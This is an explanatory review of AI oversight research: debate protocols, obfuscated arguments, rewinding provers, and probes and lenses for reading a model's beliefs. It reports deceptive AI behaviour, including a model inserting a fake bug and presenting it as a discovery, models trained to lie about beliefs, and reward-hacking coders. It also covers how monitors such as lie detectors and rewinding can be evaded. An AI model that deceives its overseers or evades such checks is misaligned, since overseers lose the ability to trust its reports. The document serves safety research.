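| True, rests on the studies | 0 (dishonest) | 0.25 |
| True, needs all 30 steps | 0 (dishonest) | 0.033 |
| False, needs all 30 steps, flaw impossible to locate | 0 (honest) | 0 |

Bob makes the same estimates in the last two rows, though in one he is lying about a sound proof and in the other he is responding honestly to an obfuscated argument. Alice earns less than 0.0625 both times, so the protocol rejects both arguments.

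The examples also show why the stakes rise. Each round, Bob can make his error up to ρ times smaller by spreading it over the subclaims. Multiplying the stakes by ρ each round cancels this advantage, so if he lies about the top claim, he always loses more in later rounds than he saved by lying.

### Lost answers in place of accepted lies

The soundness result doesn't depend on stability. If a developer wrongly assumes that arguments in some field are stable, Alice will therefore fail to defend some true answers, but Bob can still defeat the false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Alice can lose even when both debaters know the right answer and she can answer every subclaim, because every argument she can produce is unstable.

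Setting ρ high enough to admit such arguments would remove most of the benefit. The number of debates needed before training receives a useful signal grows roughly with ρ^d, where d is the number of rounds. With a ρ of 4 and six rounds, that is about 4,000 debates. A million-step proof split into ten parts each round needs a ρ of 10, and therefore about a million debates, as many as there are steps to check.

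How much this matters depends on which true claims have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might treat mathematical proofs and empirical findings separately. Such a protocol would use proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, for mathematical subclaims and probabilities for the rest. They call it an optimistic hope that all the relevant problems divide this neatly.

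In a comment under the protocol's announcement, Barnes praised the technical work but thought it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break claims into parts. Another researcher replied that it should change the view of most people who knew of the problem, because they had not realised that obfuscation threatens only completeness. Barnes said she had always seen it as a completeness problem, since soundness was always possible by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She thought the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the original post.

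Barnes is right about those examples, since the protocol treats a fragile honest argument and an obfuscated one alike. But the theorem achieves more than a blanket refusal would, because it identifies a class of long arguments that an overseer can accept without checking them in full. It also guarantees that obfuscation outside that class gives a debater no advantage. This is a substantial gain for an overseer who mainly fears being deceived.

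It does less for an overseer who needs the answer. Barnes would like a protocol that accepts an argument when debaters could quickly find the flawed branch if there were one, which would let in some large and fragile arguments. Even this would miss things a model has learned but can't support with any argument people could follow. One proposed example is a model that has learned to translate between two languages without seeing a text in both. No one has measured how common such cases are. The researcher who replied to Barnes suggested a way to test how often stable arguments exist. Debaters would argue over whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, with the proof visible only to them and not to the judge. They would have to argue from what makes a proof natural, and it is unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

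Protocols of this kind can, at least in theory, reject a false conclusion without locating its flaw, but they can't confirm a true conclusion when the only available arguments for it are fragile or too long. A reliable reading of what the model believes might help in those cases, so interpretability is needed for less than the obfuscation problem first suggested.

### Restoring the model and asking again

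Every debate protocol so far relies on a capable opponent who argues for the truth. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need one. It relies on the fact that an overseer who runs a model can save its state, ask a question, then restore the saved state and ask a different question, and the model will have no memory of the first. A person questioning another person can't do this. The cross-examination rule from the OpenAI experiments used the same idea, with questions put to an earlier copy of a debater.

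The method applies to a fixed procedure that repeatedly consults an outside source, such as human judgement or a database. Guan and colleagues give the example of an AI that reads hundreds of pages of company records to determine which laws the company broke. The model, called the prover, runs the procedure and computes a long record of it, including every answer it claims the outside source would give. It doesn't send this record to the overseer. To see each entry, the overseer restores the prover to the moment when it had just finished the record and asks for that entry alone. The prover can't adjust its reply to fit the other questions because its restored state doesn't contain them, so it has to answer as though the record were already fixed.

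The overseer then checks whether the procedure leads from the claimed answers to the claimed result. The prover must write its record in an error-correcting code, which turns even one wrong step into differences across much of the record. The overseer is therefore likely to catch a single mistake in the calculation by reading a few entries, whereas a single flaw in a debate can stay hidden. The overseer also checks whether the claimed answers are true. No code can help with that, so the overseer picks some at random and checks them against the outside source.

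As with the arguments that Barnes and Christiano considered, random checks work only if a false result requires many false answers. Guan and colleagues make this a condition. A procedure is ε-robust on a given input if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the answers are wrong. To reach a false result, the prover must falsify more than that fraction, and a number of random checks proportional to 1/ε will probably catch at least one false answer. If ε is 0.3, each check has a less than 70% chance of missing, and the chance that 80 checks all miss is less than one in two trillion. The condition rules out any conclusion that depends on every answer being right.

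Guan and colleagues tested how much computation the method takes on a task adapted from the original debate experiment with handwritten digits. They trained a classifier like the judge in that experiment. The procedure gives the classifier many random selections of six pixels from one image and checks whether most of them lead it to name a particular digit. As the number of selections rose from 256 to about 67 million, the median number of times the overseer consulted the classifier stayed between 74 and 80. The theoretical chance of accepting a false result was about one in a trillion. On the largest task, the overseer took about an eighth as long as running the procedure directly, while the prover took about 60 times as long as a direct run.

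These figures show that the checking takes little work, but they are weak evidence that the method suits real oversight. Every prover in the digit experiment was honest, so only the proof supports the claim that the method protects against cheating. The researchers also chose 50 images on which the procedure was robust. They point out that an overseer could have estimated a simple majority without any prover by sampling about 80 selections. The method is needed when later questions depend on earlier answers, which never happened in this test.

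The guarantee also fails if a cheating prover has storage that the overseer doesn't rewind. A model that could save a note to an outside file might record the first question, read the note after its state is restored, and invent an answer to match. The overseer would have to save and restore everything the model can write to, or cut off its access. That is harder for an agent that works with files, websites and other agents than for a model that only answers questions.

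Rewinding requires control over the model's state but no understanding of it. The overseer can use the saved activations without interpreting them. This avoids the risk of misreading them, but the method can confirm only what follows from a procedure the overseer has specified. If the model reached its answer through a rule of thumb that nobody has written down, the overseer has no procedure to check.

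### Whether training finds the winning strategy

All these results show that good strategies exist, but training still has to find them. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues object in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) that most theoretical work on debate has ignored this step. They model debate as a learning problem in which the debaters don't know in advance how the judge decides. The debaters receive one question after another and see only the judge's verdict on each, not the right answer.

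In a small example of what can go wrong, a question has two possible answers, and Alice can support hers with a good argument or a bad one. The good argument leads the judge to the right answer whatever Bob replies, but if she uses the bad one, the judge agrees with Bob. Suppose Bob tries to minimise the number of debates he would lose in the worst case. He always loses when Alice is right and argues well, so all his strategies have the same worst case, and always agreeing with her is as good as any other by that measure. If Alice happens to start with the wrong answer and the bad argument, which has a probability of one in four, Bob agrees with her and the judge agrees with Bob. Alice then wins every debate with the wrong answer, so she never has a reason to change it.

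Lechner and colleagues fix this example by changing what Bob minimises. If he counts only the debates he could have won, his best strategy is to contradict Alice every time, and she then makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average. In another of their examples, though, opposed debaters who both follow this principle can still be wrong in half of all rounds, while two debaters who cooperate to learn the judge's standard make at most one mistake. The researchers conclude that training methods with cooperating agents deserve more attention.

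The examples are tiny and artificial, so they don't predict how training would go with language models. They do show that the existence of a winning strategy doesn't guarantee that training will succeed, and the proof behind prover-estimator debate has this gap. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a good Bob exists by describing a procedure that would build him, which corrects his probabilities at each step wherever Alice could tell them from the truth. They note that nobody could run this procedure, because each step needs the true answers. Actual training would have to produce a similar Bob some other way.

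Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that a developer could tell from Alice's average payoff whether training had worked. But a dishonest Alice's payoff is limited only if Bob plays well, and in the example with two arguments she wins every debate because he doesn't. Brown-Cohen and colleagues partly address this risk by recommending several training updates for Bob for each one Alice receives, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her current strategy.

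Learning is even harder when the judge sometimes errs. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the right answers, the share of mistakes can fall to about the share of corrupted feedback. Lechner and colleagues prove that debate doesn't guarantee this. In some of their constructions, a learner who would make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge makes mistakes in proportion to k × d when the judge gets k rounds wrong, even if the debaters cooperate. Each wrong verdict therefore does more harm when the learning problem is harder, and the learner can't tell which verdicts were wrong.

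## The argument that reading a model's beliefs removes the need to find the flaw

In a debate, a judge learns what a debater knows only from its arguments. In the RSA example, each side could say only that the other's case must contain a mistake somewhere, but only one of them believed its own conclusion. If an overseer could read that difference from the debaters' activations, the overseer could decide between them without anyone having to find the flawed step.

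This would also serve the purpose behind debate. Barnes and Christiano wanted models to tell people everything they know, including the expected consequences that led a model to recommend a plan. That would include a debater's knowledge that its own conclusion is false.

Reading a model's beliefs would take little compute. A linear probe on a layer with 5,000 activations needs about 10,000 arithmetic operations per token, whether the argument has thirty steps or a billion. By contrast, the number of random checks needed to find a single flaw grows with the length of the argument.

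The probe also wouldn't have to be very precise. An overseer who knows that exactly one of two debaters is lying can reject the one whose score looks more dishonest, without choosing a threshold. If the two debaters resemble a random pair of dishonest and honest cases, the chance of rejecting the liar is the probe's AUROC. A probe that matched the AUROC of 0.979 from *AgentDecept* on debaters would pick out the liar about 98% of the time.

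The overseer does have to read the model's belief about the conclusion, rather than its beliefs about the individual steps. Barnes and Christiano's recipe for obfuscated arguments in formal logic shows why. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and asserts both A and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false. The debater then defends each of them the same way with new statements, which produces four claims. Again exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After twenty rounds there are about a million claims, and the debater can sincerely consider each of them 99.9999% likely to be true.

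A probe that scored each of those claims as the debater wrote it would find almost nothing wrong, and a probe that averaged over the whole transcript would miss one insincere sentence among a million sincere ones. The overseer could instead ask the debater whether F is true, read its activations as it answers, and then rewind it so that the question doesn't affect the debate.

### Four premises

The argument works only if all of the following are true:

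1. The debater has a settled internal representation that its conclusion is false.
2. An overseer can read that representation without following the argument.
3. A detector that developers trained on questions with known answers still works on questions whose answers they don't know.
4. The detector still works once developers train models in its presence.

The first premise can fail before anyone builds a detector, because a debater can defend a false conclusion without disbelieving it.

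### Three debaters with a false conclusion

By definition, a debater making an obfuscated argument knows that its conclusion is false, and researchers have built models in roughly this state. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, count a false statement as a lie only if the model believes it is false when making it. They trained some models to believe that the user is a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, one of these models used the feminine "je suis allée". When asked directly whether the user was male or female, it wrote in its private reasoning that it knew but should deny knowing, and then denied it.

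The belief affected a translation unrelated to the denial, which is good evidence that it was settled. But it was a simple belief that the researchers had deliberately implanted, so the experiment shows that models can be in this state but not how often debaters would be. If a debater were in this state, an accurate reading would let the judge reject the conclusion without knowing which step was wrong, as the argument promises.

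A second debater might be sincerely mistaken. A perfect detector would then correctly classify it as honest, but that would not reveal the mistake. The detector could even mislead the overseer if the debaters are two copies of one model, as in the experiments by Carro and colleagues, because both copies share the mistake. The copy assigned the true answer would think it was defending a falsehood, so an overseer who favored the debater with the higher honesty score would reject the true answer.

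Neither side knows that the conclusion is false, so this isn't strictly an obfuscated argument, but the overseer can't tell that from the transcript. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) criticises earlier lie-detection benchmarks for conflating a model's lack of knowledge with active deception, so a good score on one of them doesn't show that a detector responds to lies. Barnes and Christiano were mainly concerned with models that know a plan will have consequences people wouldn't like, and for that purpose an honest mistake is acceptable. It is less acceptable to an overseer who needs the right answer.

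The third debater has no single verdict for a probe to read. Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning from knowledge that comes from generalising over data. The second kind may consist of many rules of thumb that never combine into one stored judgement. Imagine a model that assesses bridge designs using separate rules that respond to the proportions of the deck, the choice of steel and how the report is written. The wording of the question determines which rule counts most. The model gives a design a 30% chance of being safe when asked plainly, but 70% at the end of a long technical argument. A probe might read both figures accurately, but neither is more truly the model's belief than the other.

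Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found a simpler case of a model using information that it didn't have ready to report. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, a tool that lists words a model is poised to output at each point in its processing, whether or not it ever outputs them. The researchers showed Claude a passage with lines of similar length and asked it to continue. Claude broke its own lines at about the right column, so it was using the line length, but no number appeared in the lens. When they asked how long a line was, Claude answered 46, and numbers appeared in the lens at twenty points in the passage. The researchers then replaced the representations of numbers in the forties with those of numbers in the sixties. The answer changed to 65, but the same swap didn't move the line breaks.

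Asking the question had made the information readable. A direct question might do the same for the bridge model, and the answer would be useful if it stayed the same however the overseer phrased the question. But that answer may not be the judgement that led the model to argue as it did. The swap shows that the two can differ, because it changed what the model reported but not what it did.

There is some evidence on the other side, because models do sometimes settle on one reading of an ambiguous input. When Gurnee and colleagues fed Claude Sonnet 4.5 a blend of two country names, the early layers tracked the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the network, the activations were close to those for one country or the other. However, working out which country a word refers to is much easier than working out whether the conclusion of a long argument is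 true. Until someone shows the same for such conclusions, the argument fully covers only the case where the debater knows it is wrong.

### What current tools can read

The Jacobian lens is useful for the second premise because it needs no labelled examples of lies. For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues measured how a tiny change in the activations there would change the activations in the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. These rates of change form a matrix. Averaging it over a thousand prompts gives a matrix J, which captures what a pattern of activations generally disposes the model to say and leaves out the peculiarities of any one prompt. For activations h, the lens then computes

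word scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

where W is the matrix the model itself uses to turn its final activations into scores for the next token, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax makes the scores add up to 1. The researcher reads the top of the list.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears in the lens although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped its representation for that of "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this type, swaps redirected the answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5. This is better evidence than a probe usually provides, because a probe can pick up information that the model encodes but never uses.

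One example comes close to the kind of case the belief-reading argument depends on. In a pre-release test, Claude Opus 4.6 looked for a bug in an operating system kernel, found none, and decided to insert a fake one and present it as a discovery. The word "panic" appeared in the lens at the comma where the model changed course. "Fake" appeared at the verb "add", before the model had written any word suggesting deception. Someone reading the lens could have become suspicious without understanding the kernel.

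Another experiment resembles a debate because the model argued for a position it had rejected. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between options such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. Where it had a clear preference, they wrote the start of its reply to commit it to the other option. It then argued for that option in 88% of cases. Although its reply contained no objection, the word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens just after the forced choice.

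That is encouraging, but these were preferences. When the researchers made the model state a plain error, such as the wrong capital city, it nearly always corrected itself or stopped. A dishonest debater would have learned to argue fluently for false statements, and this experiment can't show whether the lens would still detect an objection in such a model.

The lens also produces only a list of separate words, with no indication of how they fit together, and this limit matters more in a debate than elsewhere. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't amount to the claim that spiders have eight legs. In a debate, "false" is likely to be on the list for both sides, since each calls the other's claims false. The overseer needs to know which claim the debater considers false, but can't tell from the list.

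Words on the list can also reflect a model's general disposition. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and had become more broadly misaligned. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared even when a user asked for an ordinary function to check credit card numbers, with no test to cheat on. Such words would help in deciding whether to trust the model in general, but if they always appear, they can't separate the model's true conclusions from its false ones.

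The lens can't show most of what happens in the network. The patterns it can describe account for at most 10% of the variation in activations, and practised, automatic processing can bypass them entirely, as it did with the line breaks. Gurnee and colleagues therefore don't claim that watching the lens is enough to catch a model with bad intentions. A model that had argued dishonestly often enough might do it without any of the relevant words appearing in the lens.

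Neel Nanda, who works for a competitor, reviewed the work at Anthropic's request. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026), he is persuaded by the evidence that models have a working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives approximate access to it. He and two colleagues reproduced several of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a weaker open model, but failed to reproduce those on rhyme and arithmetic, possibly because of their own errors. Nanda expects the lens to miss important things and to raise many false alarms. He would use it to come up with explanations for a model's strange behaviour but would want other evidence to confirm them, and a judge deciding a debate would need that confirmation too.

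Tools designed to detect lies are easier to score. Cooney and colleagues tested four of them. One has a second model judge the reasoning that the first model writes before answering. Another uses the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" when asked follow-up questions. The other two are probes, including a new one called Did-You-Lie, which reads the activations after the model is asked whether it lied. Cooney and colleagues scored the tools by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest statements it passes, so guessing scores 0.5.

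When the researchers instructed models to lie, the two probes and the probability method had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85. Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, detection was better on the more capable ones. On 13 models the researchers had trained to lie, the two older methods scored 0.52 and 0.50, and Did-You-Lie scored 0.65. The judge that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but this overstates how well it detects lies, because the researchers had chosen models that discuss their hidden beliefs in their reasoning.

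Suppose a judge thinks a debater is equally likely to be lying or honest, and a detector then flags the debater as lying. If the detector scores 0.65 and makes both kinds of error equally often, the chance of a lie rises to only 65%. If it instead flags 94% of lies and 3% of honest denials, the rates Hollinsworth and colleagues reported, the chance rises to 97%. The results of belief-reading therefore depend heavily on how accurate a detector would be on real debaters. Cooney and colleagues conclude that claims about a model's beliefs with, say, 95% confidence are "well out of reach for current methods", though they think detectors could be useful as one of several tools in an audit.

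Cooney and colleagues also show that a high score can be unreliable. A well-known linear probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) reportedly caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false positive rate. That figure fell to 73.2% when Cooney and colleagues corrected an inconsistency in the code that set the probe's threshold.

Role-play is a further difficulty for using probes in debate. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), earlier work found that deception probes often flag fiction and role-play, which suggests that they respond to something broader than deception. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight linear probes on models playing characters with false beliefs and also reports failures on role-play. A debater assigned a side is playing a role, whether or not that side is right. A probe that responds to role-play might therefore flag both debaters, and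 its scores would be little help in identifying which one was lying.

### Amodei's optimism and Nanda's doubts

Researchers disagree about how far better tools could close these gaps. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that a model's behaviour is an unreliable guide to whether it is deceptive, because deception would distort that behaviour. He compares questioning a model about its intentions to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He hopes for an "MRI for AI" that would reveal many problems, including a tendency to lie. He would bet strongly on interpretability reaching this point within five to ten years, and Anthropic aims for it to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

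Amodei bases this on how quickly the field has moved. Anthropic's researchers had identified more than 30 million concepts in one of the company's models. In an exercise, several teams had found the flaw their colleagues had planted in a model, some using interpretability tools. But Amodei adds that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so 30 million would be about 3% of them. The Jacobian lens, which came later, fits his account of fast progress, though its developers are more cautious about what it can rule out.

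Nanda once believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but has since argued against that view. His objection applies even if models hide nothing. Networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so the concepts overlap, and every tool for separating them makes errors. A researcher who finds no sign of deception also can't be sure there is none. Nanda thinks people who dismiss behavioural tests as unreliable are holding interpretability to a lower standard. He expects neither approach to provide highly reliable safeguards against systems far more capable than people, unless there is a major breakthrough, perhaps made by AI systems. He still values interpretability because its mistakes are likely to differ from those of other methods.

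One reply to Nanda was that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception in it. Another researcher answered that existing explanations account for something like 20 to 50% of even the tiny parts of models they address. Nanda added that techniques for reconstructing a model's activations could let unwanted information through unnoticed.

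A better reply is that companies put great effort into making their models' words sound friendly and honest, and much less into shaping their internals. The internals of a commercial model may therefore be more trustworthy, relative to what it says, than academic experiments suggest. Nanda agreed in principle, but he had proposed behavioural tests that he thought could still work despite that effort, such as asking many copies of a model the same questions when they can't coordinate, or editing a model's written reasoning so that the model concludes nobody is testing it.

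Direct comparisons so far don't clearly favour either side. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite work in which probes did at least as well as monitors that read only text, for example at detecting models that lie in response to unsafe requests. They also cite a study in which access to a model's internals didn't help an AI agent audit it.

Nanda's point about missing things matters more when an overseer uses belief-reading to accept a conclusion than to reject one. To reject a false conclusion, the overseer needs to find that the debater disbelieves the claim. A detector that missed most of what goes on in the network could still show this if its alarms were trustworthy. To accept a conclusion on the debater's word, the overseer has to be confident that there is no disbelief anywhere in the network, which Nanda considers extremely hard to prove, and that the debater isn't mistaken. Prover-estimator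 debate falls short in accepting true conclusions, not in rejecting false ones, so it most needs help with the task for which belief-reading is weakest.

### What the remaining premises would require

Developers train probes on questions they can answer, and on those questions a model's belief usually matches what its supervisor would say. A probe could learn to predict either the belief or the supervisor's answer and score equally well. To show that a probe works on questions developers can't answer, researchers would need cases in which the model's belief was right and the label was wrong, and independent evidence of what the model believed.

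That evidence is hard to get. Cooney and colleagues point out that showing a model secretly believes something already requires a form of lie detection, so researchers can only build tests from lies that are detectable in some setting. In their own models, the lies are visible in the written reasoning. An overseer would most need to catch a debater whose disbelief showed up only in its activations, but nobody could confirm that such a debater belonged in the test.

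Testing the premise about training requires a different experiment. Researchers would have to train a model using a detector's verdicts, then use a method not involved in the training to measure how often the model lies. If the detector flagged the model less often but the model lied as much as before, the training would have taught the model to evade detection. Cooney and colleagues didn't train any models against their detectors, and they call doing so an important next step.

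## Whether a probe reports the model's belief or a supervisor's

A probe learns from labels that people supply, and people can label only the cases they understand. The third premise of the belief-reading argument is that the probe still works on cases people don't understand. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, gave the best-known reason to doubt this. Christiano had already helped to describe the obfuscation problem, but by the time of the report he thought the most severe difficulties with debate and similar methods would remain even if those methods worked as intended.

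### A diamond in a vault

The report's example is an AI system that guards a diamond. One part, the predictor, takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the footage the camera would record if the system took those actions. The system searches for a sequence whose predicted footage looks good to people, then carries it out. Some sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. Such a sequence might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would look the same as if the diamond were safe.

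The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it couldn't predict what a tampered camera will show. Developers could therefore add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" A reporter does the same job as a belief-reading probe. Developers would train it on simple scenarios in which people can tell what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly about complicated ones.

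Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the direct translator looks for the diamond among those points. The human simulator ignores most of that information and uses the actions and the predicted footage to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

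| What happens | A person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes it in full view | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief takes it and tampers with the camera | Safe | Stolen | Safe |

The two reporters give the same answers on the cases that people label correctly, so their loss on those cases is the same. Adding the third case to the training data would give the human simulator the lower loss, because the label is wrong and only the human simulator matches it. Every mistake in the labels has this effect.

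### The missing labels in a debate

The same gap appears when an overseer trains a probe on debaters. The debater's belief and a well-informed supervisor's opinion agree in the labelled cases but differ when an argument is obfuscated, and the probe's training data includes no labelled cases of this kind.

Suppose a debater has only two relevant activations. The first is 1 if the debater believes the conclusion and −1 if it doesn't. The second is 1 if a supervisor would accept the conclusion and −1 if not. The overseer trains a linear probe to score true conclusions near 1 and false ones near 0, but every labelled example is either (1, 1) or (−1, −1).

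| Probe weights | Score for (1, 1), true | Score for (−1, −1), false | Score for (−1, 1), obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| (2, 2) | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| (0, 4) | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The labels don't distinguish between these probes, so other features of the training determine which one it produces. Logistic regression usually includes a penalty on large weights, which makes it rely most on whichever activation varies most. If both activations are equally strong, training settles on equal weights, and the obfuscated argument scores 0.5. If the second activation is three times as strong, with values of 3 or −3, the smallest weights that separate the labelled examples equally well are (0.4, 1.2). The obfuscated argument is now (−1, 3), which gives a weighted sum of 3.2 and a score of 0.96, so a judge who trusted this probe would approve the false argument.

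Debate could make this error more likely. The judge's verdict determines the reward, so training favours debaters that can predict what will convince the judge, and a strong debater may well represent that prediction prominently in its activations. This is a conjecture, but it gives an overseer a reason to test for this error in particular.

One remedy is to label some of the cases in which supervisors are fooled. In the OpenAI physics debates, the researchers knew the right answers and could have correctly labelled obfuscated arguments that the judges, who didn't know the answers, would have accepted. Those labels would rule out a probe that predicts the judges' opinion. Christiano and colleagues considered the same idea for the vault, in which a person devises an attack on the camera and then labels the result. If the camera has a hundred weaknesses and the attacker uses one, an observer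 who checks only a few others will miss it.

They object that a better-informed human simulator would still fit the labels. A reporter could predict what a person would conclude after checking all hundred weaknesses. It would answer every training question correctly, but still call the diamond safe after an attack that relied on physics nobody knows. Similarly, in the debates, a probe that predicts what a physicist would think would work on textbook puzzles but fail on questions physicists can't answer.

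Christiano and colleagues then let people learn from AI assistants, and assume for the sake of argument that debate and related methods train those assistants successfully. They object that this may take too much computation. Networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts their weights to reduce their errors. A network may learn some things this way with much less computation than any process that also explains them to people. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take far more computation to train if it also had to explain why a protein folds as it does. An overseer with a realistic amount of computation would then have labels only for what people and their assistants could understand, and a reporter that predicted their conclusions would fit all of those labels.

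Christiano and colleagues develop this argument as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" needs to describe only one plausible situation in which the method fails. The game can show that labels don't guarantee an honest reporter, but not that training would produce a dishonest one. They say it isn't obvious which of the two gradient descent would find. They also find it plausible at first sight that training would favour the honest one, the "direct translator", since the predictor has already inferred what is going on and the reporter only has to translate.

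Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a contest proposal for separating the two reporters without labelling the hard cases. It uses a pair of worlds that look identical on camera, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. The equivalent in a debate would be a sound argument and a flawed one that a supervisor couldn't tell apart. But a probe could respond to some other difference between the arguments, so passing this test would not prove that it reports the debater's belief.

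### A search for truth without labels

Another approach uses no human labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduces contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction in a model's activations that follows the logical rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Burns and colleagues thought that few features other than truth would follow this rule.

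The method needs a set of yes-or-no questions but not their answers. It turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations on both. It then subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each of them, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply read the last word. A linear probe gives the "Yes" text a probability p⁺ of being true and the "No" text a probability p⁻. Training adjusts the probe to minimise this loss, averaged over all the questions:

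(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own, it would allow a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. The second term prevents this by penalising the probe unless one of the two probabilities is close to zero.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
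| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The probe's final answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the average is 0.85, which means yes. Swapping the two values gives 0.15, which means no, but leaves the loss unchanged. The method therefore sorts the questions into two groups without determining which group is "yes". Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading was more accurate on the test questions, which requires labels, but they also outlined a way to choose without labels.

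Contrast-consistent search was right 71.2% of the time on average across ten datasets and five models. The best comparison based on the models' own answers scored 67.2%, and probes trained on correct labels scored 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. Most models weren't affected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. Contrast-consistent search still scored 83.8% on that model. This was early evidence that a probe could recover a right answer when the model gave a wrong one.

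A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss doesn't single out truth. A probe can reach the lowest possible loss, zero, by using any feature that divides the questions into two groups, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. It outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for one group, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 for the other. The loss is zero because the two numbers always add up to 1 and one of them is always zero.

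The proof shows only that such probes can exist, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested which probes training finds. They asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the probes had learned to identify the added word perfectly instead. In a more realistic version, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion of the review from an expert called Alice. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive or negative.

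Another experiment comes closest to the case of a supervisor with a blind spot. Alice classified texts by topic correctly, except that she always gave the wrong answer when the text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. The prompt didn't include her answer to the final question. Almost half of the probes from contrast-consistent search reproduced her wrong answers on company texts and gave correct answers on the rest. Two simpler label-free methods were mostly unaffected.

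When the prompt states Alice's opinion, the probe might be checking only whether the word "positive" or "negative" occurs twice, so Farquhar and colleagues don't claim to have found a representation of her beliefs. They argue more broadly that a model has good reasons to represent the beliefs of many people and groups, since this helps it predict what they write. Those beliefs are usually as consistent as the model's own, so adding more rules of logic to the loss would not exclude them or a human simulator. Burns had suggested that a model would contain few enough truth-like features for researchers to list them and pick out the one that represents the model's own beliefs, but Farquhar and colleagues expect there to be too many.

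### Later methods

Researchers have since tried to stop prominent features from interfering with these searches. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups similar pairs of activations and normalises each group separately, which should remove a feature such as "Banana" before the search begins.

A more successful method trains the model on its own labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from the others and no two contradict each other. They then fine-tune the model on that set. On tests of mathematical correctness and common misconceptions, this worked as well as fine-tuning on the correct answers.

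In one of their tests, the model had to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. Human annotators were right only 60% of the time. The model reached 80% without labels, the same as with correct ones, so it wasn't limited to what its supervisors could have told it. But annotators who do little better than guessing may not share a wrong opinion that a model could reproduce, whereas an obfuscated argument would lead most supervisors to the same mistake. The method also failed completely when the researchers secretly preferred poems that mention the sun and asked the model to judge which poem was better. The method finds a concept that the model already associates with the task, which isn't guaranteed to be truth.

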